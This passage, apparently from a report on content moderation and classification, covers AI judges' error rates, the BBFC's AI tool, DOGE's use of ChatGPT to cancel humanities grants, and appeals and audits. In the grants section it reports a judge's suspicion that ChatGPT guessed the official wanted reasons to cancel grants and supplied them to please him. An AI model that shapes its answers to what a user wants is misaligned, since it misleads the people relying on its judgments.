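The judge is right about 95 per cent of the items, yet only 15 per cent of its flags are correct. There are so many acceptable items that a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the violations do. In general, if p is the share of items that break the rule, c the share of violations caught and f the share of acceptable items wrongly flagged:

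share of flags that are correct = pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)f)

If 10 per cent of items broke the rule, two thirds of the same judge's flags would be correct. If 1 per cent did, the share of compliant items it wrongly flagged would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent for half its flags to be correct.

Test results can hide this problem. Half the comments in the Reddit test were popular, so its scores do not show how many flags would be wrong on a site where the model was looking for something rare. The problem is also a reason not to have a model examine every post, which would otherwise be a good defence against organised complaints. Posts that users report probably include a higher share of real violations, at least when the reports are honest.

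The platform could have people check every flag before acting, but at one minute each, 58,500 flags would take 975 hours. A second AI judge with the same error rates would be cheaper. If its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, it would confirm 8,100 correct flags and 2,475 wrong ones, so 77 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. But models are often trained on similar material and may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second check would remove far fewer wrong flags.

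### When there is no agreed answer

The example assumes that someone knows which 10,000 items break the rule. Even with a harm test, people can find it difficult to tell. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content policies, described one case in a talk published by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*. Twelve employees had spent a year reporting images of child sexual abuse. When Facebook asked them to decide separately which images to report, they agreed only about 40 per cent of the time.

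Willner thinks that public debate pays too much attention to a platform's values and too little to the difficulty of sorting content consistently. This is a good point about harm tests, because a picture either shows a child or does not, and better training and more information should bring reviewers closer to the truth. With a value test, it is harder to separate the sorting from the values. Willner recalls that moderators in India, told to remove anything "sexually explicit", began taking down photographs of people kissing and holding hands because that was how they understood the rule.

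In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) measured how much people disagree about which values a post expresses. They trained 1,079 Americans to recognise Schwartz's values, then had them score 5,211 posts from X. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who scored it thought it expressed equality and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some saw a reminder to be humble about judging others, while others saw little or no humility in it.

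The average correlation between two people's scores for the same post was 0.20, where 1 means they ranked the values in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. For a person and GPT-4o, it was 0.17. This measure makes agreement look worse than it is, because most values score 0 in most posts and small differences can change the order a lot. But some of the disagreement came from people's own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

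Disagreement like this changes what counts as an error. Suppose a second panel reviews the million items and finds 30,000 violations, consisting of the original 10,000 plus 20,000 that the judge had "wrongly" flagged. With the same verdicts as before, the judge now has 29,000 correct flags and 29,500 wrong ones, so about half its flags are correct instead of 15 per cent.

Researchers often deal with disagreement by averaging people's scores, and the models do well by that standard. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores were slightly closer to the average than a typical person's were. But if half the readers give a post 6 for humility and the other half give it 0, a model that perfectly predicts the average of 3 would be wrong about every reader.

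Epstein and colleagues suggest predicting each person's view separately. They asked people 25 questions about sample posts and used the answers to adjust a model's scores. The correlation with that person's own scores rose to 0.33, higher than the correlation between two people's scores. This is a sensible way to arrange someone's own feed, but it would not help a censorship board, because a ban applies to everyone, including people who interpret the film differently.

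## AI in classification offices and governments

Public bodies already use AI to judge content, but they give it very different amounts of power. Britain's film board uses software to flag scenes for its staff, who set every rating. In the United States, two officials used ChatGPT to help decide which humanities grants to cancel, and rejected the agency head's objections.

### Flagging scenes in Britain

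HBO Max opened in the UK in March 2026 with a catalogue that the BBFC had rated with the help of AI. The board developed its own tool for the job, the first it has used. The tool marks violence, nudity, bad language and similar content in each title. The board's compliance officers review the marked content, then choose the age rating and write the content advice.

With the tool, the board finished the catalogue in six months. It estimates that the work would otherwise have taken about 1,570 officer working days. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is elapsed time and the second is labour. Six months contains about 125 working days, so 13 officers without the tool could have finished just as quickly. The labour saved depends on how many days officers still spent on the catalogue and how much work it took to build the tool.

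An officer can correct a false alarm by watching the scene. A scene the tool misses is a more serious problem, because the officer may never watch it. The board could measure how often this happens by having some officers watch a sample of titles in full, without the tool, and comparing the results.

It makes sense for a person to decide the rating because some of the board's rules, such as the one about glamorising cannabis, are value tests. The tool might still influence how an officer applies them, since an officer who starts with a list of drug references and swear words may pay less attention to the story around them.

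The officers will probably do less of this work. The board expects HBO Max to start producing BBFC ratings for its own new releases, as Netflix and Prime Video already do. The board trains Prime Video's staff and audits the company's decisions. It has good reason to share the work, since it rated 1,315 films for cinemas in 2025, more than in any previous year. But a streaming service, unlike the board's officers, has a commercial interest in milder ratings.

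### Letting software set the rating

In Australia, software can produce the rating. The government can approve a classification tool, whose ratings then have the same legal standing as the Classification Board's. Netflix has used one there since 2016. Its staff watch each title and tag the content, and the software turns the tags into a rating by applying rules meant to match the national guidelines. Britain does roughly the reverse, using software to look for the content and a person to judge it.

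The Classification Board can revoke a tool's rating and substitute its own. This is a useful safeguard against the tool's mistakes, but only when somebody notices them.

Many developers of mobile and online games get their ratings from a questionnaire run by the International Age Rating Coalition, a group of ratings bodies. A developer answers questions about content such as violence, sex and drugs. The system applies the rules of each country or region to the answers, so one game can receive several different ratings. It does not need AI, because it never examines the game. It relies on developers to answer honestly, and it works best for questions about what a game depicts, since few developers would admit that their game makes crime look attractive.

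Officials can test any of these systems by comparing its ratings with a board's, but a high rate of agreement may be misleading. Only 4 per cent of the films the BBFC rated for cinemas in 2025 received an 18. A tool that never gave an 18 but matched the board on every other film would agree with it 96 per cent of the time, yet get every adults-only film wrong. A trial should therefore report agreement for each rating separately, and count how often the tool was too lenient and how often it was too strict.

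### South Africa's plans

South Africa's Film and Publication Board has approved a strategy for AI but has not yet used generative AI to classify anything. Malinga (2026) reports in *FPB plans AI-powered oversight of streaming, social platforms* that the board wants to explore the technology for monitoring, classification and case management over the next three to five years. Makhosazana Lindhorst, its acting chief executive, hopes AI will help the board handle more material and make more consistent decisions.

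AI could well help with the volume of material. Consistency is less certain, because language models can give different answers to the same question. A model can also be consistently wrong and repeat the same mistake across a whole catalogue, where human examiners might have made it only occasionally.

The board already uses simpler software that searches social media and the wider internet for keywords linked to harmful or prohibited content. Each match produces an alert that staff can investigate. Staff also spot-check streaming services for missing age ratings and ask the services for the reports behind their ratings. In September 2026, the board's enforcement committee fined 21 distributors a total of 16.175 million rand after physical and online inspections.

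South African law may be awkward to turn into a policy prompt. Malinga describes it as protecting people from content that could cause "moral, emotional or psychological harm". Psychologists can look for evidence of emotional or psychological harm, but "moral harm" might mean only that someone comes to hold the wrong opinion, in which case a test for it would be a value test. The board would need to decide what the phrase means before giving it to a model, because otherwise its meaning would depend on the model.

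### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in total, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research and public programmes in subjects such as history and literature. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the grantees' lawsuits, used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct the cancellation process.

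In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as having a low, medium or high connection with DEI and related subjects, or marked it "N/A" if it had none. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, then took over the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration.

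Before meeting the agency's leaders, Fox searched the grant descriptions for keywords such as "gay", "indigenous", "equality" and "melting pot". He sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. His keywords also included "tribal", although Congress had specifically authorised the NEH to support work on the culture of tribal communities.

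Fox then used ChatGPT to look for reasons to cancel the grants that NEH staff had marked "N/A". He gave it each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, followed by a factual explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

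This was a poor policy prompt even for its own purpose. The words "at all" set a very low threshold, and most projects in the humanities have some connection with a group of people or their culture. The question was also about a project's subject, not its message, so a book attacking DEI ought to have received a yes as well. Some of the answers had little to do with any ordinary meaning of the term:

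| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering yes |
|---|---|
| An edition of surviving laws from ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Digital copies of old Boston Pops concert broadcasts | They would share "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| A whaling museum's display of a whale skeleton | It would be an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
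| A history of how plastics companies influenced building codes | It showed the industry's influence on city officials |

The whaling museum had used the word "inclusive" in its own description, so ChatGPT may have done little better there than a keyword search. McMahon suspected that the model inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but the words "at all" in the question might alone explain the answers. Someone could test this by giving ChatGPT the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question.

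Other answers were easier to defend as classification. ChatGPT answered yes for *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour, because it dealt with violence against women and amplified "marginalized voices". Fox testified that he agreed, and that the project was "inherently related to DEI" because it was about marginalised women during the Holocaust.

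### An agency head with no say

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's ratings in the lists he sent to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, but he saw that some of the reasons made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where a reason showed no DEI component, there was "no justification" for cancelling the grant, but he conceded that the choice was Fox's ("it's your decision"). Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

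Fox had told McDonald the day before that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that neither the White House nor the budget office had pressured them, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. They spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden, largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. When lawyers asked McDonald why one project on Jewish history was on the list to keep, he did not know.

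DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters and sent them under McDonald's name. One version said that grantees' projects no longer suited the agency's "needs and priorities" and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, and every recipient got the same text, so grantees could not tell which part of a project had led to the cancellation. Some grantees had made plans that depended on the money. The philosopher Katalin Balog had taken leave from teaching, as her grant required, and lost the rest of the grant partway through the year.

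The grantees learned how DOGE had used ChatGPT only because they sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision, none of them about AI. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more.

Cavanaugh told the grantees' lawyers that he did not regret people losing income, because reducing the federal deficit was more important. According to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), he and Fox also acknowledged that they had not reduced the deficit.

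### Why the government lost

On 7 May 2026 McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. The first was that DOGE had no authority over the grants. Congress had given decisions about NEH funding to the agency's chair, who must consider an expert council's advice before awarding a grant. McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf".

Her second ground was the First Amendment. The government argued, correctly, that it does not have to pay for every kind of speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it fund family planning programmes on condition that they did not promote abortion. But officials in that case were applying a limit Congress had set on what the money could support. Congress had set no such limit on NEH grants, and had asked the agency to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture. The grants also paid for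 scholars to express their own views, not the government's. McMahon concluded that DOGE had cancelled 1,057 grants because it associated them with a viewpoint it disliked.

This reasoning allows some value tests in public funding. For example, if Congress decided that the NEH should fund only ancient history, officials could presumably refuse a project on modern Paris. They would have a much weaker case if they cancelled an existing grant because they disliked the historian's conclusions.

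The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against government discrimination. ABC News quotes McMahon as finding that DOGE "blatantly used protected characteristics" such as race and gender to choose grants. She objected to officials treating "the mere mention of a woman" as a sign that a project lacked merit.

McMahon rejected the government's further suggestion that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of the grants by viewpoint. Fox had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument," she wrote. On this reasoning, an official who uses AI to apply an unlawful value test is as responsible as one who applies it by hand.

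Much of the research on AI moderation measures accuracy, but the government would have lost this case even with a more accurate model. McMahon held that "it did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because officials may not punish a viewpoint even if they identify it perfectly.

Officials can do the same thing without AI. In *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California*, Zinshteyn (2026) reports that federal agencies admitted screening research grants at the University of California for words related to diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19. The agencies ended more than a thousand grants. Unlike a keyword search, ChatGPT gave a written reason for each verdict. A spreadsheet of reasons looks carefully reviewed, even if nobody has checked them.

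McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and notify everyone affected, but did not order it to pay the money immediately. The agency has begun to restore the grants, according to MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Other courts do not have to follow McMahon's decision because she is a trial judge. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear a similar dispute over University of California grants, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). That refusal does not mean the Court agrees with the lower court's decision.

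### Testing the values of AI models

Governments also want to control the values that AI models express. In Russia this is still at the planning stage. Antonova reports that on 13 August 2026 the technology company Yandex presented the government with a concept for testing whether models conform to the country's spiritual and moral values. The test would give models a set of tasks and compare their answers with reference data. A month earlier the State Duma had passed a law to support AI development, aimed mainly at "sovereign" and "national" models.

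Russia's 2022 decree treats protecting these values as a matter of national security. It leaves some questions open, including how to rank most of the values, and whoever writes the reference answers will have to decide them. Yandex makes AI models, so it could end up helping to design a test that its own products have to pass.

Critics worry about the purpose of such rules as well as their wording. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* describes Russia's AI legislation as turning AI into a propaganda weapon. The organisation is not neutral about Russia, and it criticises the legislation in general, not Yandex's test. The worry is still reasonable, because Russian streaming services have already widely cut films and series to suit official values.

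In China, a company must assess a chatbot's safety and register it with the authorities before offering it to the public. Under the 2024 version of the technical standard, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering the listed risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also prepares 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all questions about politics.

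Officials also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they put batches of questions, many politically sensitive, to each model. An employee of one company said that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The staff consulted people at other companies and guessed at what to change, and the model passed on the second attempt after months of work. Hollywood screenwriters had a similar problem with the Production Code, but they could argue with the censors about a particular scene.

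The Chinese government says its rules protect national security and the public interest while the technology develops. The obvious objection is that the rules keep people from learning about events the government would rather not discuss. Users can see when a question has been refused, but they may not realise that a smooth official answer has left something out.

The United States government tests only the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order does not restrict which chatbots companies sell to the public. Agencies enforce it through their contracts, and a supplier that breaks the terms may have to pay for its model's replacement. Suppliers can show compliance in part by disclosing the instructions they give their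 models.

Trump's stated reason for the order was that ideology makes AI less accurate. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when asked for pictures of them. The complaint is fair, since agencies need accurate information. But the order names DEI as its example of an ideological dogma and lists related ideas, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, without naming any from the political right. A supplier could reasonably conclude that some kinds of bias are riskier than others. Companies may also prefer to train one model for all their customers, so a rule for government offices could affect what everyone else reads.

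The order is probably easier to defend legally than the grant cancellations, because a government has more freedom to choose its own tools than to punish other people's opinions. The order would be harder to defend if officials used contracts to punish a company for the output of its public chatbot.

### Who could disagree with the machine

The cases differ in who wrote the standard, who could reject a result, and what the people affected knew:

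| Case | Who wrote the standard | Who could reject a result | What those affected knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tool for HBO Max | The BBFC, after consulting the public | The officer rating the title | The board publicised the tool |
| Netflix's tool in Australia | The government wrote the guidelines, Netflix the software's rules | The Classification Board | The government announced its approval |
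| Humanities grants | Fox, in one undefined question | Fox and Cavanaugh, but not the agency's head | Nothing about ChatGPT until they sued |
| Chinese chatbot tests | State bodies | Officials | Companies may not learn why they failed |
| US purchasing order | The president | The agency buying the model | Suppliers can read the terms |

People often propose keeping "a human in the loop" as a safeguard for AI decisions. The NEH had several, but Fox, who could read every answer, had no wish to disagree with ChatGPT. NEH staff had marked many of the grants as unconnected with DEI, and McDonald objected in writing, but they could not stop Fox. By contrast, a British compliance officer who thinks the tool has misunderstood a scene can give the film a different rating.

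The evidence about these cases is also uneven. The BBFC described its tool in an annual report, where organisations tend to write about their successes. Most of what the public knows about the NEH comes from documents and testimony that the government had to hand over in a lawsuit. The British tool may seem to make no strange mistakes only because no outsider has looked for them.

Court records have the opposite bias, and McMahon naturally chose striking examples to explain her ruling. The Roman laws and the whale skeleton show that ChatGPT made absurd mistakes, but not how often. To find out, several people would need to judge a random sample of the descriptions Fox used against a written definition of DEI, without seeing ChatGPT's answers.

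## Appeals, published reasons and audits

Appeals let people challenge particular decisions, and written reasons help them decide whether a challenge is worth making. But most people never appeal, so measuring how often a board or platform is wrong requires an audit, in which someone re-judges a random sample of its decisions. In 2020, the digital rights group EFF argued that the automated moderation that platforms were adopting during the pandemic should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. In 2026, EFF wrote that automation had become permanent, but platforms had not fully adopted many of the safeguards.

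### Who may appeal

| Decision | Who may appeal | Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| British video rating | The company that submitted the video | Video Appeals Committee | Overrule the BBFC |
| Australian rating | The minister, the applicant, the publisher or a "person aggrieved" | Classification Review Board | Make a fresh decision |
| Indian certificate or cut | The applicant | A High Court | Overturn the decision or send it back |
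| American film rating | The film's producer or distributor | A panel drawn largely from the film industry | Change the rating by a two-thirds vote |
| Removal by a platform in the EU | The user, or someone who reported the post | The platform, then an outside body | The platform can restore the post, the outside body can only recommend it |

The rules on who may appeal affect which mistakes are discovered. Under the BBFC's *Terms and conditions*, the company that submitted a video has 42 days to appeal after the board offers a rating. Distributors have little reason to complain that a rating is too mild, so a system like this mostly corrects decisions that were too strict.

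Australia also considers appeals from people who want stricter ratings. Australian Classification's *Apply for a review of a classification decision* defines a "person aggrieved" as someone with more interest in the work than an ordinary member of the public. Applicants generally have 30 days to apply and must pay $10,000, a small expense for a film studio but enough to deter most readers of a book. The review should take up to 20 days, or 40 in some cases, once the board has arranged a meeting.

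The BBFC has a much more open scheme for content on mobile networks. Its *Appeals and Complaints* describes the scheme as free and open to consumers and anyone else with an interest in the material. The mobile operator considers the complaint first, within five working days. The scheme considers only whether content is suitable just for adults, which probably helps keep it quick.

In India, it is not settled whether outsiders can challenge a film's approval in court. *High Court Rejects Centre's Appeal Against Order* (Jennath, 2026) reports that Kerala's High Court left the question open in June, in a case over the certificate of *Kerala Story 2*. On 4 December 2026, the Bombay High Court told the government to decide a request from the family of the late performer Vithabai Narayangaonkar to revoke the certificate of *Eetha*, a film about her (LiveLaw, *Bombay High Court Directs Centre To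 Decide Plea By Vithabai Narayangaonkar's Kin*, 2026).

The American two-thirds rule favours the original raters, because it can leave a rating in place even when most of the people hearing the appeal think it is wrong. In 2012 the distributor of *Bully*, a documentary about school bullying, said it had lost its appeal against an R rating by one vote.

### Two appeals over *Manhunt 2*

In 2007 the BBFC refused to classify *Manhunt 2*, a video game in which an escaped patient kills his pursuers. According to the BBFC's account, *Manhunt 2*, the board objected to the game's "casual sadism" and thought it might harm adults as well as children. The board also rejected a revised version from the distributor, Rockstar. In December the Video Appeals Committee sided with Rockstar by four votes to three.

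The BBFC then went to the High Court. According to *R (on the application of British Board of Film Classification)*, a case note from the barristers' chambers 5RB, the judge found the committee had made two legal errors. It had looked for actual harm, although the law referred to harm that "may be" caused, and nobody can observe a game's effects before its release. It had also treated a minister's remark in Parliament about works with a "devastating effect" as a legal test, when the minister was only giving an example.

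The judge told the committee to decide again. In March 2008 it applied the corrected test and again ruled for Rockstar by four votes to three. Rockstar would have lost both times under the American two-thirds rule. The BBFC gave the revised game an 18 certificate.

The committee split almost evenly even though everyone involved was applying a harm test. A court can correct the test an appeal body uses, but the body's members may still disagree about the result. Although Rockstar eventually won, the dispute kept the game out of British shops for about nine months after the first refusal. *Freedman*'s requirement that any restraint before judgment be brief was meant to prevent this kind of delay. Determined players may still have obtained the game, since the European Audiovisual Observatory cites a newspaper report that it was easy to buy online.

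### Misread letters about *Gender Queer*

*Gender Queer* is an illustrated memoir by Maia Kobabe about coming to identify as nonbinary and asexual. In April 2023 Australia's Classification Board allowed shops to sell it without restriction, with advice that it was not recommended for readers under 15. Bernard Gaynor, a campaigner against the book, applied for a review. He complained mainly about a drawing based on ancient Greek art, which he said showed a man having sex with a child. In July a majority of the Review Board kept the original rating.

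The Review Board had received hundreds of letters from the public. It gave little weight to those in favor of a stricter rating, explaining that they were overwhelmingly "broadly anti-LGBTQIA+" and contained little evidence that the writers had read the book.

In *Gaynor v Minister for Communications* (2024), Justice Jackman of the Federal Court of Australia checked this description against the 611 submissions, 576 of which opposed the rating. Even on a generous definition, only 66 of the 576, or about 11.5 per cent, were hostile to LGBTQIA+ people. Most objected that the book tolerated or promoted paedophilia. Jackman held that "no rational person who had actually read the submissions" could have described them as the board did.

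The minister argued that the board had no duty to consider public submissions in this case. Jackman replied that once the board had treated them as relevant, it had to understand them. The court cancelled the board's decision and ordered a new review, but did not decide whether the submissions were right or what rating the book should have.

The Classification Review Board's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2025) records that three new members then read the book and all 837 pages of submissions. They refused Gaynor's request to speak to them, saying they already had detailed written arguments from him and others. They found that about 50 submissions seemed to copy points from an email he had sent to his subscribers. Another 82 were identical petition emails carrying 100 names each. The panel noted that some writers said they had not seen the whole book, and that signing the petition did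 not show that someone had. It accepted that the submissions reflected these people's views, but would not assume that they reflected the views of the wider public.

In April 2025, almost two years after Gaynor applied, the Classification Review Board announced that the new panel had unanimously given the book the same rating. This panel did not side with the campaign either, but its description of the letters matched the evidence.

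The case is a good argument for publishing reasons. If the first panel had announced only a rating, nobody could have shown that it had misunderstood the letters. A language model asked to summarise thousands of complaints could make the same mistake. Asking it to list the complaints behind each claim would let a person check the count, as Jackman did.

Reviews of Australian classification decisions are rare. The annual report of the Classification Board and Classification Review Board lists only two for 2024–25, one of them Paramount's appeal over *Gladiator II*, and neither changed a rating. Reviews do sometimes change the result. When X Corp, which runs the social network X, appealed over a video that the Classification Board had banned by refusing to classify it, a majority of the Classification Review Board gave it an adults-only rating, while a minority wanted to keep the ban.

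### India without its film tribunal

Until April 2021, an Indian film-maker could appeal to the Film Certification Appellate Tribunal, which cleared *MSG* within a week. The government then abolished the tribunal, along with eight other appeal bodies, and sent film cases to the High Courts, according to The Hindu's *What is the Film Certification Appellate Tribunal* (2021).

Firstpost's *Overburdened High Courts, delayed film releases* reported that the tribunal had settled most appeals in one or two hearings, and predicted that the courts would be slower. The tribunal did not always side with film-makers, and its rejection of the documentary *En Dino Muzaffarnagar* amounted to a ban. In PeepingMoon's *CBFC chairperson Prasoon Joshi clarifies on the abolishing of FCAT*, Joshi, the chair of the censorship board, defended the tribunal's abolition as part of a wider reform that would save public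 money, and said few films had needed the tribunal.

The case of *Jana Nayagan* suggests that a court can act quickly without settling the dispute. On 9 January 2026, the day the film was due in cinemas, a Madras High Court judge ordered the board to certify it immediately. ThePrint reports that two other judges suspended the order the same day. On 27 January they set the order aside and sent the case back, ruling that the first judge "ought not to have gone into the merits", according to Verdictum's *Madras High Court Sets Aside Single Judge's Order Directing UA Certificate*. The producers later withdrew the case, and the board cleared the film in July. The old tribunal existed to reconsider such decisions, so it could have ruled on the film itself.

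Courts are better suited to checking whether officials followed the law. In September 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court found that the regional officer who refused to certify the Punjabi film *Chardikala* had no authority to do so, according to LiveLaw's *CBFC Regional Officer Lacked Authority To Refuse 'Chardikala' Film Certification* (2026). A specialist tribunal might have missed this if it had focused on the film's content.

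### Complaints about platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users several ways to challenge a platform's decision. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking the law or the platform's own rules must send the person who posted it a notice describing the relevant facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to appeal.

The duty to disclose demotion is valuable because users can easily miss that a post has been demoted. But the duty may not cover a feed that ranks every post by the values it expresses. A post with a low score may have broken no rule, and the platform could then argue that it has nothing to explain.

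Article 20 requires platforms to let people complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, including people who reported a post and disagree with the platform's response. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and a platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. An appeal therefore cannot consist only of one language model checking another. However, a busy employee could still approve whatever the model recommends without much independent thought.

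Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. They pay little or nothing, and the body should normally decide within 90 days, but its decisions do not bind the platform. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

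Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also set up an Oversight Board that began taking cases in 2020. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. It chooses only a small share of the cases users submit, usually ones that raise wider problems.

In one of the Oversight Board's first cases, Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although the rules allowed nudity for health awareness. Meta, then called Facebook, restored the post and said there was nothing left to decide. The board ruled anyway in January 2021. It recommended that users be able to appeal to a person, and that the company regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals.

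A case from Colombia showed how software can multiply one person's mistake. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon criticising police violence to a bank of forbidden images, and Meta's software automatically removed matching posts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 per cent won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case, which meant its software could keep removing the image from other people's posts.

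### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that are overturned. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 8,000. The reversal rate is 40 per cent, but it doesn't measure errors among the 980,000 removals that nobody appealed. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the platform's error rate across all removals could be anywhere from 0.8 per cent, if none of the unappealed removals were mistakes, to 98.8 per cent, if all of them were.

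Appeals are not a random sample of decisions. People are more likely to appeal if they expect to win or have a lot at stake, and they cannot appeal a decision they don't know about. Variety India's *New Online Certification System Enables I&B Ministry To Certify Feature Films* reports that India's board certified 71,963 films from 2020–21 to 2024–25, more than 11,000 of them with cuts or other changes. High Courts received only 21 challenges between 2021 and 2025. This could mean that most film-makers were content with the cuts, or that they could not afford to delay a release and go to court.

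Reversals also happen for reasons other than a wrong result. The High Court's ruling on *Manhunt 2* and the Federal Court's ruling on *Gender Queer* both count as reversals, but in each case the second decision was the same as the first. The Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's outside bodies, rules for the user by default if a platform does not send it the disputed content. The reversal rate is even less informative when it is based on very few cases. According to CMS's *The BBFC bans a video game*, the BBFC refused to classify *Carmageddon* in 1997 and did not refuse another game until *Manhunt 2* ten years later. It lost both appeals, but a reversal rate of 100 per cent does not mean that all its ratings were wrong.

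A random audit avoids these problems. If auditors check 1,000 of the million removals and find 100 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 10 per cent. The usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The true rate is therefore probably about 8 to 12 per cent, or 80,000 to 120,000 wrong removals. The 8,000 successful appeals would have corrected at most about a tenth of these.

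That audit would miss posts that broke the rules but stayed up. The platform needs a separate sample for those, and it may have to be large. In the earlier example of an AI judge, about one in 940 of the posts it passed broke the rule, so a random sample of 1,000 passed posts would contain only about one violation. Auditors could take more of their sample from posts the model rated borderline, then adjust the result to correct for the uneven sampling.

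Under a value test, people may not agree on which removals were mistakes. Auditors could therefore have three people judge each removed post without seeing the model's verdict or one another's. Suppose all three reject 40 of 1,000 removals and disagree about another 60. The platform could then report that 4 per cent of the removals were clear mistakes and 6 per cent were disputed, instead of combining them into a single error rate of 10 per cent.

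### Judging the whole system

*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) argues for judging content moderation as a system rather than post by post. In March 2020 Facebook banned adverts for medical face masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its software blocked volunteers sewing masks for medical workers but let through some scammers' adverts. A volunteer who won an appeal could have advertised again, but even several successful appeals would not have shown whether the ban was too strict overall.

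Douek's argument rests on two principles, proportionality and probability. Proportionality means weighing free speech against other interests, such as safety and privacy, and giving stronger reasons for more severe restrictions. Probability means accepting that any rule applied to a huge number of posts will produce mistakes, so platforms have to choose between wrongly removing acceptable posts and wrongly leaving up harmful ones. Douek wants platforms to be much more candid about their error rates.

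This approach is persuasive for harm tests, because people can at least try to compare the harm done by each kind of mistake. Facebook might reasonably have accepted blocking some volunteers to stop many scams. Under a value test, a missed violation usually means only that some people see an opinion the operator dislikes, which is a weak reason to accept many wrongful removals.

System-wide review can show that errors are rare, but that doesn't help someone whose film was misjudged. It may also overlook a small group that suffers most of the errors. The Little Sisters bookshop's problems with Canadian customs, for example, might not have shown up in a national average. Individual appeals let people like its owners present evidence that an auditor might not think to collect.

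### Accuracy and legitimacy

Accurate decisions may not be enough to make AI moderation legitimate. In *Content Moderation by LLM*, Tao Huang (2024) argues that researchers focus too much on whether language models make correct decisions. Platforms exercise power over speech without the democratic approval that a government can claim, so they need legitimacy, which depends on whether people have good reason to accept how they use that power.

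Tao Huang separates easy cases, which have clear answers, from hard ones, which involve complicated facts or conflicting values. Easy cases need accuracy, speed and openness. In hard cases, people may reasonably disagree about the right answer, so the decision needs a well-reasoned explanation and the user needs a chance to take part.

On this view, language models are most useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, finding context for human reviewers and helping users participate. For example, a model could prompt a user to explain why they quoted a slur before a human reviewer decides whether to remove the post. Tao Huang thinks speed and cost make language models less attractive for easy cases, but this objection has weakened as small models have improved.

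The argument fits value tests well, since whether a film discredits the family will often be a hard case. But accurate sorting matters more than Tao Huang's proposal may suggest, because a user whose hard case is wrongly treated as easy may get a quick verdict and no real hearing. A platform would also need to audit the sorting, by having several people judge a sample of the cases the model marked easy. Frequent disagreement among them would show that the model was treating hard cases as easy.

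A fair procedure also cannot make every rule acceptable. Russia could publish excellent explanations for banning films under its values law and give directors prompt hearings, but that would not answer the objection that the state should not be enforcing those values.

### Whether the explanation is the real reason

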